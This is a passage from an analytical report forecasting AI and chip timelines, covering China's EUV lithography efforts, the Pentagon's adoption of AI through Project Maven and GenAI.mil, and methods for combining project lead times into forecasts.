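Optics are the hardest part. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, each with dozens of extremely thin layers. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it. After eleven reflections, roughly the number in an ASML machine:

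0.70^11 ≈ 2%

If Chinese mirrors reflected 65%, less than 0.9% of the light would reach the wafer, and the machine would print at less than half the speed. The mirrors must also be smooth enough and aligned well enough to keep the pattern sharp. ASML gets its mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, which takes months to make them. An institute in Changchun passed EUV light through a working optical system in early 2025, but one of Reuters' sources said it was still several steps behind Zeiss in accuracy and consistency. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* calls the Chinese machine crude by Western standards.

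The light source also needs work. ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin, up to 50,000 times a second. According to Asia Times, ASML's sources deliver close to 600 watts, compared with around 100 for a system developed in Harbin. The Harbin design uses an electric discharge as well as a laser, and some analysts doubt it can be scaled up much. Another team, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converted 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while commercial machines need about 5.5%.

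The startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source of just over 15 watts in October 2026 and expects commercialization to take three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that Langdao measured the light where the tin emits it, whereas ASML measures it after mirrors have collected it. The specifications support this, because a 1,000-watt laser at just over 2% efficiency would produce about 20 watts at the tin, and less would reach the rest of the machine.

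### ASML's own timetable

ASML's EUV machines took 12 to 13 years to get from prototype to volume production. ASML delivered two research machines in 2006, to laboratories in Belgium and New York. In early 2008 AMD and IBM used the New York machine to print one layer of a working test chip. Samsung and TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2018 and 2019.

The light source caused a large part of the delay. Tom's Hardware covers most of the history, and The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* adds information about the 250-watt machines.

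| Year | Light source power | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 10 watts | Demonstration equipment |
| 2012 | Up to 11 watts | Early customer machines, while exposing wafers |
| 2013 | About 40 watts | Longer runs by Cymer, ASML's supplier |
| 2017 | 125–150 watts | Early production machines, still too slow for high volume |
| 2018–2019 | 250 watts | Commercial production |

On ASML's timetable, a Chinese machine finished in early 2025 would produce a test chip in early 2027 and reach volume production in 2037 or 2038. The goal of 2028 is therefore not especially ambitious. But a test chip shows only that the machine can print a pattern, and a fab needs a whole set of machines that run around the clock. Even if China made a working EUV chip in 2028, most of the time ASML took to get from a finished machine to volume production would still lie ahead.

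China could, however, move faster than ASML did. If Harbin's 100-watt figure is comparable to ASML's measurements, China's light source in 2025 was at a stage ASML reached between 2013 and 2017. ASML needed another one to six years to reach 250 watts. At that pace, China would reach 250 watts between 2026 and 2031. Developing the mirrors and the ability to manufacture complete machines could take longer.

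### The case for a faster Chinese buildup

China can increase its supply of AI chips without EUV. It already has 7-nanometer lines and years of experience with repeated patterning, and may soon depend less on foreign machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion lithography machines in July, for limited commercial use. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its older, non-immersion machines have processed more than 10 million wafers and run more than 92% of the time. This claim, reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), comes from the company via a state newspaper, but large-scale use would be hard to fake for long.

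Chinese industry is also better organized than it was. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes Huawei as a project manager that invests in lithography suppliers and gets fabs to try their machines. A new toolmaker can't improve its machines unless a fab runs them, and a fab has little reason to risk its output on them. The Soviet government directed the work at Zelenograd, but Zelenograd had no customer like Huawei with its own money at stake.

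Huawei will launch its Ascend 960DT AI chip in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). These dates are three quarters and one quarter earlier than planned, respectively, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Two further generations are due in 2028 and 2029. Huawei also links more of its weaker chips together to match systems with fewer, stronger ones. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that another Chinese designer, MetaX, says an AI chip made entirely with domestic processes entered mass production in May.

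China knows that an EUV machine can work and roughly how, which ASML did not know in 2006. It can also draw on former ASML staff and study old ASML parts. The Soviets had a similar advantage with the atomic bomb and tested their first one four years after the Americans did. If the same applies here and China makes working chips in 2030, the date the insiders give, volume production could follow by about 2033.

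### The case for a slower one

The new domestic machines may still depend on foreign parts. Stanciuc reports that the most advanced one, which SMIC is testing, uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If engineers took the lenses from older machines, they can build only as many new machines as they can find lenses for. The EUV prototype also depends on salvaged parts. A program that relies on salvaged parts can produce a convincing prototype years before it can produce a second batch.

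*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites Korean experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China's announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. He says an earlier Chinese DUV machine also attracted attention, but he has yet to hear of its use in mass production. South Korea competes with China in chips, so its experts may lean toward skepticism, but the light source figures support their doubts.

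Huawei's schedule gives launch dates but no quantities, and the company says its production capacity can't meet domestic demand. It designed its Atlas 950 system for up to 8,192 processors, but the one it showed in July 2026 had 1,024. Its chips are also four to five years behind Nvidia's, which is close to the Soviet lag of the late 1970s. The 960DT's peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers is about the same as that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. At the 4-bit precision that newer chips support, the 960DT reaches 4 × 10^15, compared with 35 × 10^15 for training on Nvidia's VR200, due in late 2026.

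Memory supply may limit output of AI processors even if SMIC expands. The Chinese memory maker CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation memory technology in September 2026, but the two products it unveiled were for phones and similar devices. The memory stacks used in AI processors require additional manufacturing steps, which CXMT has to master at high volume. Zhao expects the industry's shortage of AI memory to ease after mid-2028, but computing chips to remain scarce after that.

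Tighter export controls could delay China's chip buildup, since SMIC still relies on foreign equipment and spare parts. They could also speed up Chinese toolmaking later. ASML's finance chief has said that the MATCH Act, a proposed US law, would push China to build its own tools, though ASML has an interest in keeping its Chinese customers.

The slower case is stronger for EUV, because the prototype still lacks adequate mirrors and enough light, and volume production is most likely in the mid-2030s. The faster case is better supported for chips printed with DUV, since those production lines already exist and their output is growing. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) includes a forecast that China will meet 66% of its own demand for advanced chips by 2035, which is consistent with China continuing to expand production on older machines and getting its own EUV machines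 late. By then, about 16 years will have passed since the United States began blocking EUV sales to China, nearly twice as long as Samsung took to reach the frontier with tools it could buy.

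## Getting advanced AI into military use

A government that has enough chips and a capable model still has to get the model to units that can rely on it. The US military once took AI software from funding to combat use in about six months, but spreading it through the forces took years. New weapons usually take more than a decade to field.

### From a contract to a trained unit

The military first needs a contract that permits its intended uses. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, claims that online marketplaces and more flexible contracts have cut the time it takes to choose a vendor from months to less than ten days (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). Agreeing on terms can take much longer. By August 2026, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses had led to a lawsuit, and the two had not reached an agreement.

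Security officials then have to approve the software for the network it will run on. This approval, called an authority to operate, can take up to 18 months, according to Stanley. The requirements depend on how secret the data is. The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and levels 6 and 7 cover classified data.

The most secret networks have no connection to the internet, so engineers have to install each new version of a model on servers inside them. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Microsoft announced the service 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, so some of that work must have come before the release.

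A model also needs military data. Without it, the model can answer general questions but can't tell an officer where the enemy's vehicles are. Drew Cukor, who led the Pentagon's Project Maven in its early years, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Maven drew on 179 data sources at the US command for the Middle East in 2024. To recommend a strike, the software also needs data on which aircraft are nearby, how much fuel they have and how long they would take to arrive.

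Testing has to cover the conditions troops will face. Maven's developers trained their first software on drone video from the Middle East, but the area where they deployed it looked different. They revised it six times in about eight days, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Finding a mistake in a campaign plan takes much longer than spotting a truck that software has mislabeled, which an analyst can do at a glance.

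Finally, units need training and doctrine (the agreed rules for who does what and who decides). In August 2025 the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access to Maven on one secret network. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that an agreement of October 1, 2026, opened it to the whole service, including the reserves. That summer, before the agreement, only about 5,500 Marines had used Maven in a month, roughly 3% of the active force.

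| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a vendor | Pentagon practice in 2026, by Stanley's account | Less than 10 days |
| Security approval | Pentagon practice in 2026, by Stanley's account | Up to 18 months |
| Hosting on a top-secret network | GPT-4 | 18 months |
| Building a first tool on military data | Project Maven, 2017 | 6 months from funding to combat use |
| Correcting it in the field | Project Maven, 2017 | 6 updates in about 8 days |
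| Extending access to a whole service | Marine Corps | 14 months |

Several of these steps can overlap, so their sum would overstate the total. Doctrine has no comparable figure.

### Project Maven, 2017–2026

Project Maven has the longest record of any American effort to get modern AI into operations. In late April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team of six to apply machine learning to drone video. Drone video was a sensible place to start because the military collected far more of it than analysts could watch, and an occasional miscount of vehicles would do little harm.

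Allen (2017) describes how the project built its own computing clusters and had people label more than 150,000 images. The team showed early versions of the software to analysts, who told the team when it was going wrong. In early December, analysts began using the software on drone missions against the Islamic State. This was six months after funding began, by Allen's count, and a little over seven months after Work's memo.

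Maven's next stage took longer. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. Palantir built Maven Smart System, which combines many sources on one map and lets a user select a target, compare ways to strike it and send the order. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. The reduction in staff might be smaller in a real war.

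The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for Maven in May 2024, worth up to $480 million and initially covering five of its eleven combatant commands. A year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude became Maven's language model.

Maven had a central role in the war with Iran that began in early 2026. CSIS reports that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Terrill cites officials who put the total at more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. These counts reflect how fast staff could process targets, not whether the targets were correct, and they don't separate Claude's contribution from that of older image-recognition software. One unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project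 Maven* estimates that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster.

According to press reports, the military used Claude through Maven during the war, which began about 15 months after the Palantir partnership. A commercial model can therefore go from a signed partnership to use in combat in 15 months or less when the software, data connections and trained users are already in place.

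On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it formal approval and a more secure place in the budget. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, adds that he moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's AI office. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, called the timeline aggressive in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), and it is unclear whether officials met it. Troops had already been using Maven in combat for years, so the date of formal approval is a poor measure of when the military fielded it.

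User counts are also hard to interpret. Palantir claims that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have become about 127,000 by September 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) reports more than 100,000, so the claim looks roughly right. But the same rate implies only 5,000 users in May 2024, and Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress that year that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. The figures probably use different definitions of a user.

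### The 30-day target and GenAI.mil

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) issued an AI strategy meant to speed up the whole process (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth told the AI office to arrange for users to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models but set no deadline for having the arrangement working.

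Hegseth also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. He gave seven "pace-setting projects" six months to show users a first demonstration. The projects include AI agents for planning and managing battles. He accepted more risk for the sake of speed, writing that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as intended.

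One of the seven projects is GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. The Pentagon announced on February 9 that it would add ChatGPT (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). Users got it on August 31, almost seven months later (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). xAI's Grok arrived the same day, although Hegseth had announced it in January and MeriTalk had described it in February as already on the portal. A forecast that used the announcement dates as launch dates would have been more than half a year too early.

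This delay suggests allowing several months for a new supplier, even for unclassified use. Officials approved ChatGPT and Grok only up to level 5. Both came from suppliers that were new to the portal, and a new version of an approved model should need less work, so the 30-day target may still be possible.

GenAI.mil grew quickly, reaching one million users after two months and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The most recent figure, from September, is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors have access. By comparison, Under Secretary Emil Michael put the total number of Pentagon AI users in spring 2025 at about 80,000 (Smith 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield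 Integration Accelerates*).

Most of the known uses are office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* mentions memos, slides and award recommendations, and reports that some service members doubted the portal could do much more. Officials have also used it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). ChatGPT's version can help with travel forms and with unclassified planning and logistics. Users have built more than 100,000 custom agents. These uses make staff familiar with AI, but they are weak evidence that units fight differently.

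### Models on classified networks

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since agreed to provide theirs. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists these three companies, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, as already operating on GenAI.mil at levels 6 and 7 in July. That is unlikely, because Vincent later reported that ChatGPT and Grok had just arrived at level 5. The list probably describes agreements covering classified networks in general.

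Getting a model into Maven takes more than an agreement. After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, contractors had to remove Claude from their military products. Michael admitted that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and couldn't easily turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. When CSIS published its account, it was unclear which model, if any, would replace Claude in Maven. In late August, a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic illegal.

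### Why weapons take longer

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, measures how long major weapons programs take to reach initial operational capability, the point at which some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 43 programs that had reached this point took 11 years on average. Another 17 that had not yet reached it expected to take about 12.4 years.

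The true average is probably higher. GAO had no usable date for 15 other programs, including several so late that they were drawing up new schedules. The average also leaves out canceled programs, the same selection bias that affects lists of successful wartime projects. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended canceling it.

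Weapons take longer to field than software partly because engineers have to build and test a missile or a ship, and factories then have to produce it in quantity. A copy of an AI model costs almost nothing, and an operator can replace a bad version within a day. GAO also blames the way the Pentagon manages its programs. The Pentagon sets requirements years in advance and then works through the stages in order, whereas leading companies release a basic version and improve it as customers use it.

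Software can be just as slow to develop when the Pentagon manages it like a shipbuilding program. Much of the work on the GPS control system was software, and GAO found in 2019 that problems had accumulated because the developers hadn't acted on users' feedback. The Maven team, by contrast, had asked for feedback from the beginning.

Programs also go faster when the technology already works. The Pentagon has a special procedure for projects that should take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an existing aircraft, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

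Equipment may also go unused after it is delivered. The Army bought nearly 10,000 early versions of a headset that displays information in front of a soldier's eyes. The headsets didn't meet soldiers' needs, and GAO reports that they will go into storage.

How soon a military can field an AI system depends heavily on what the model goes into. A model that advises staff through existing software can be in use within months, but one designed to fly a new aircraft can't be used until the aircraft is ready.

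### Chinese targets and purchases

China's armed forces reveal little about the AI they use. Their strategists expect today's "informatized" warfare, which relies on digital networks, to be followed by "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI plays a part in most decisions and weapons. The Communist Party wants to speed up the combined development of mechanized, informatized and intelligentized forces by 2027, the army's centenary. It aims to largely complete military modernization by 2035 and to have world-class forces by mid-century.

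None of these years is a deadline for fielding a particular AI system. The 2027 goal calls for faster development but does not set a date for intelligentized forces to be ready.

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk et al., CSET, 2021) identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul et al., CSET) covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The two counts cover different periods and use different search methods, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders that year had mentioned models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

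A tender shows that a unit wants a product, and an award shows that a supplier has agreed to provide it. Neither shows whether the product arrived, worked and came into routine use. Exercises are somewhat better evidence, though state media choose what to show. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no record comparable to Maven's in Iran. Public records can also understate adoption, because the most secret purchases never appear in them.

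Chinese military units can download strong domestic models and run them on their own servers, so they may spend less time negotiating with developers than the Pentagon does. They still have to connect the models to military data, test them and train their staff. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET report by Sam Bresnick, found that Chinese defense experts shared many of their American counterparts' concerns, including poor data, inadequate testing and vulnerable networks.

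### Can capable agents remove the delay?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an organization has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers spread slowly because they were expensive and navies had to reorganize around them. AI models are cheap to copy, so by this theory their military use should depend more on organizational change than on money. Militaries that experiment and define their tasks broadly should adapt faster than those committed to one way of fighting.

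The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares AI to electricity. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses take decades to spread through an economy. He also argues that the country that benefits most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to adapt them, which may not be the one that invented them. He and Allan Dafoe have made a similar argument about armed forces.

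Both arguments would be weaker if AI develops as Aschenbrenner expects. He predicts agents that can join an organization as a new remote employee does, by reading its documents and using its existing software. The organization would then need less integration work, and adoption could jump once the agents were good enough. The agents could also help with their own fielding, for example by writing the software that connects them to military data.

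Edwards reports that the Pentagon is testing a modest version of this idea, using AI agents for parts of the security approval process, where staff otherwise write huge amounts of compliance paperwork. It is also using AI to draft routine contract language, and Stanley estimates that about 90% of the terms in such agreements are standard. These tools could save a lot of time if paperwork takes up most of the 18 months, but will save less if most of that time goes into fixing security problems or waiting for an official to accept the risk.

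GenAI.mil went from no users to two million weekly users in about nine months, so office adoption in 2026 was much faster than Horowitz's theory of slow diffusion would suggest. But using a chatbot requires little reorganization, so this case barely tests the theory. Maven is a better test. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), and the Marines now use it to file situation reports that they used to compile manually. Those changes came eight or nine years after the project began, though capable language models did not exist for much of that time.

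Newer efforts have moved faster. In September 2025, the Navy and Marine Corps tested Project Dynamis, which speeds up the transfer of data from sensors to weapons. By October 2026 it was a program of record and was delivering Maven to major commands, according to ExecutiveGov's *Justin Fanelli Details IT Modernization, Tech Pilot Strategy*. By contrast, the Pentagon has been trying since 2019 to link the sensors and commanders of all its services, and GAO found in April 2025 that it still had no framework to guide the work. The services were duplicating one another's efforts, and restrictive rules limited data sharing, which a more capable model would not change.

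Poor reliability in the field is another obstacle. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the American company Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one autonomous boat stalled and another ran into it, according to Reuters. These failures involved autonomous vehicles, so they are weak evidence about language models used for planning, but they show why commanders may want a long trial before relying on a new system.

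On this evidence, AI agents are likely to speed up coding, data preparation and paperwork first, and to have less effect on decisions about risk, authority and access. A force that already has approved networks, connected data and trained users could adopt a better model within weeks or months. A force without them would probably need at least a year or two, even if it got the same model at the same time.

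## Combining the lead times into a forecast

Once each step has a duration, a forecaster can combine them into a date. The forecaster first defines the event, then works out how much compute it needs, and only then schedules the steps, because a schedule for the wrong amount of compute will be wrong even if the durations are added up correctly.

### How much compute the event needs

This forecast is for when military units will regularly use a model that meets the working-week standard. Developers haven't published the training compute of the models that met that standard in late 2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If growth stayed on trend, the largest runs of late 2026 would have used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The examples below assume 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 290,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40% utilization.

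The final training run uses only part of the compute a state needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A state needs several times the compute of the final run if it has to discover its own methods, and less if it copies known ones.

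Running the model requires a separate compute estimate. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter (an internal number it uses in the calculation) for each token, or word fragment, it generates. A hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters would need 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 10% utilization, an H100 could generate about 250 tokens a second, enough for five agents that each generate 50. A force running 100,000 agents at once would need about 20,000 H100-equivalents, and more if the agents read long documents.

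Peak speed is a crude measure for this purpose, because running a model also depends on memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### How fast the requirement falls

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

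compute needed = compute needed today / r^t

If r is 3 per year, 10^27 FLOP falls to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. But estimates of r vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6.

| Estimate | Annual factor | 10^27 FLOP after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 4.9 years |
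| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 10^25 | 1 year |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7 months |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute as follows:

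score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much additional compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because models in the same family share a training method. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate of k is the weak point, since the first two LLaMA families give factors of 5 and 4 but LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1 to 50.

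The extreme estimates measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed, which excludes much of the improvement. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the 60× figure is a weighted average, and the median from the same work is 16×. Epoch's own guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

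The forecast should probably use a higher rate for a state that is catching up than for one trying to lead. A state that is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. But distillation doesn't help anyone surpass the best existing model.

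A state with little compute may also gain less from the same discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a modern design, the Transformer, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues at larger scales, much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from having more compute. However, the paper extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10^18.

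A state with a fixed cluster can sometimes finish a training run sooner by starting later, because the compute required falls over time. It finishes earliest if it starts when the run would take 1/ln(r) years, where r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. That is 11 months if r is 3 and about five months if r is 10. Epoch AI similarly argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. If the formula gives a two-year training run, the planner should therefore wait or find more chips.

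### The critical path

The chips, the building and the power supply can progress at the same time, but installation has to wait for the last of them. This gives the date in two stages:

earliest training date = decision + latest of (chips, building, power) + installation + training

fielding date = later of (earliest training date, date the capability exists) + remaining fielding work

The forecast can't be earlier than the date the capability first exists, because even a government with enough chips can't train a working-week model until someone has worked out how to make one. For the United States in late 2026, that date has already passed. For a government that waits for a published model, the earliest date is when the model is published, and the forecast includes no training time because the government doesn't need to train one itself.

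Only work that must wait for the new model counts as "remaining" and belongs in the sum. A military can clean its data, approve its networks and train staff on an older model during construction.

### Why parallel steps finish late

Suppose the chips, building and power each have a 50% chance of being ready by month 24, and the chances are independent. All three are ready by then with a probability of:

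0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If three teams each have an even chance of finishing by month 24, and their delays are independent, a manager who reports their shared best guess as the date for the whole project will be late seven times out of eight. For the project to have an even chance of finishing by month 24, each team needs a 79% chance of finishing by then.

If three steps start together and the duration of each follows a bell curve with a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of six, the last one finishes after 29 months on average. Adding more parallel steps makes the expected finish later, even if the new steps are no slower on average.

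The steps are often not independent. A shortage of electricians, for example, would delay both the building and its substation. If all three steps always ran early or late together, the chance of all three finishing on time would be 50%. For most projects, the chance is between 12.5% and 50%.

### Three-point estimates

A forecaster can estimate the mean and spread of an uncertain duration from its shortest plausible value a, most likely value m, and longest plausible value b. The US Navy's Polaris missile program popularized the method in the late 1950s.

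mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

When steps run in sequence, the project's mean duration is the sum of the steps' mean durations. If the steps' durations are independent, the project's standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. If the total roughly follows a bell curve, about 80% of outcomes fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean.

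The method works badly when a step has a small chance of a very long delay. For example, a grid connection might take 12 months at best, 18 most likely, and 84 at worst, as in Northern Virginia. The mean is then 28 months and the standard deviation 12. A bell curve with those values gives a wait of at least 84 months a probability of about one in 650,000, which is far too low for a delay that utilities have told customers to expect. It is better to treat such a delay as a separate scenario with its own probability, and to do the same for cancellation, which has no longest duration to put into the formula.

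### Correcting a plan with past projects

Three-point estimates still depend on judgment of what is plausible, and people who plan a project usually underestimate how long it will take. Reference-class forecasting starts instead with what happened to similar projects. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed the method from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

*How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reports that only 8.5% of the large projects in Flyvbjerg's database met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was 1% for solar power, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power. Projects built from many identical units tend to do well, which suggests that data centers are more likely to stay on plan than a first-of-its-kind lithography machine. These overruns measure cost, so they should not be used to scale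 a schedule. For schedules, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and coauthors (2014) found that 245 large dams took 44% longer than planned on average.

To correct a schedule, a forecaster divides the actual duration of each past project by its planned duration, sorts the ratios, and multiplies the new project's planned duration by the ratio that matches the confidence required. For the small set of recent chip plants, measured from announcement, founding or the start of construction, the ratios are roughly 1.0 for TSMC's first Arizona fab, 1.2 for Rapidus's AI chips, 1.3 for TSMC's second fab, 2 for Samsung's in Texas and 2.5 for Intel's in Ohio.

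The median ratio is 1.3, so a project planned to take 48 months would take about 62. Four of the five ratios are 2 or less, so a government that wants about 80% confidence should allow 96 months. Five plants are far too few for a precise estimate, and four of them haven't reached production, so their ratios can still rise.

An official might reasonably argue that her fab belongs in a different reference class because, unlike Intel's, it has a guaranteed buyer. Since every planner can find something that makes a project special, she should have to show that past projects with guaranteed buyers finished on time.

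A forecaster also has to avoid correcting for delays twice. The multiplier is for durations taken from plans. Most of the durations below come from finished projects, so they already include the usual delays.

### Does a tenfold rise in compute add a year?

Larger projects take longer because they need slower kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning a new model and deploying it.

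| Slowest step | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

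Assuming renting costs $30 million, a straight line fitted to the middle of each range rises by 1.02 years for each tenfold increase in cost, so the rule describes the table well. But this depends heavily on the last row, the new fab, without which the slope is about nine months.

Epoch AI is also inconsistent. Its text gives one to three years for a very large data center, but its table gives two to three. Near the end, it suggests that lead times might rise by only "4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase, although its rule is twelve. Leaving out the new fab and using the text's figure for the data center gives a rise of just over eight months per tenfold increase. Eight to twelve months is a fair reading of the evidence for projects that don't need a new fab.

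xAI's two sites provide a separate check. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents after a little over four months, and Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million after 15, so a roughly elevenfold increase took about eleven additional months. Both sites started with an existing building and belong to an unusually fast builder. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to take four to five years, is well outside the table's range.

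The slowdown that the rule predicts has not appeared so far. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected longer lead times to slow the growth of companies' compute. OpenAI's compute, measured in dollars, had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI has since committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Long lead times don't have to slow growth if companies start each project before finishing the last one, and investors have so far been willing to let them do this.

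For a government, the rule gives a quick first estimate, but only if suppliers will sell to it.

### The United States with existing compute

The three forecasts below all start from a decision on January 1, 2027. The most likely values are judgments, so the results are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees can change any number and redo the sum.

The simplest case is an American order to use existing chips and an existing model on classified networks. The longest lead times come from cases already described: nine months for an agreement with munitions makers, 18 months for security approval and for hosting GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud, and 14 months for extending Maven across the Marine Corps.

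| Step | Shortest | Most likely | Longest | Mean, months |
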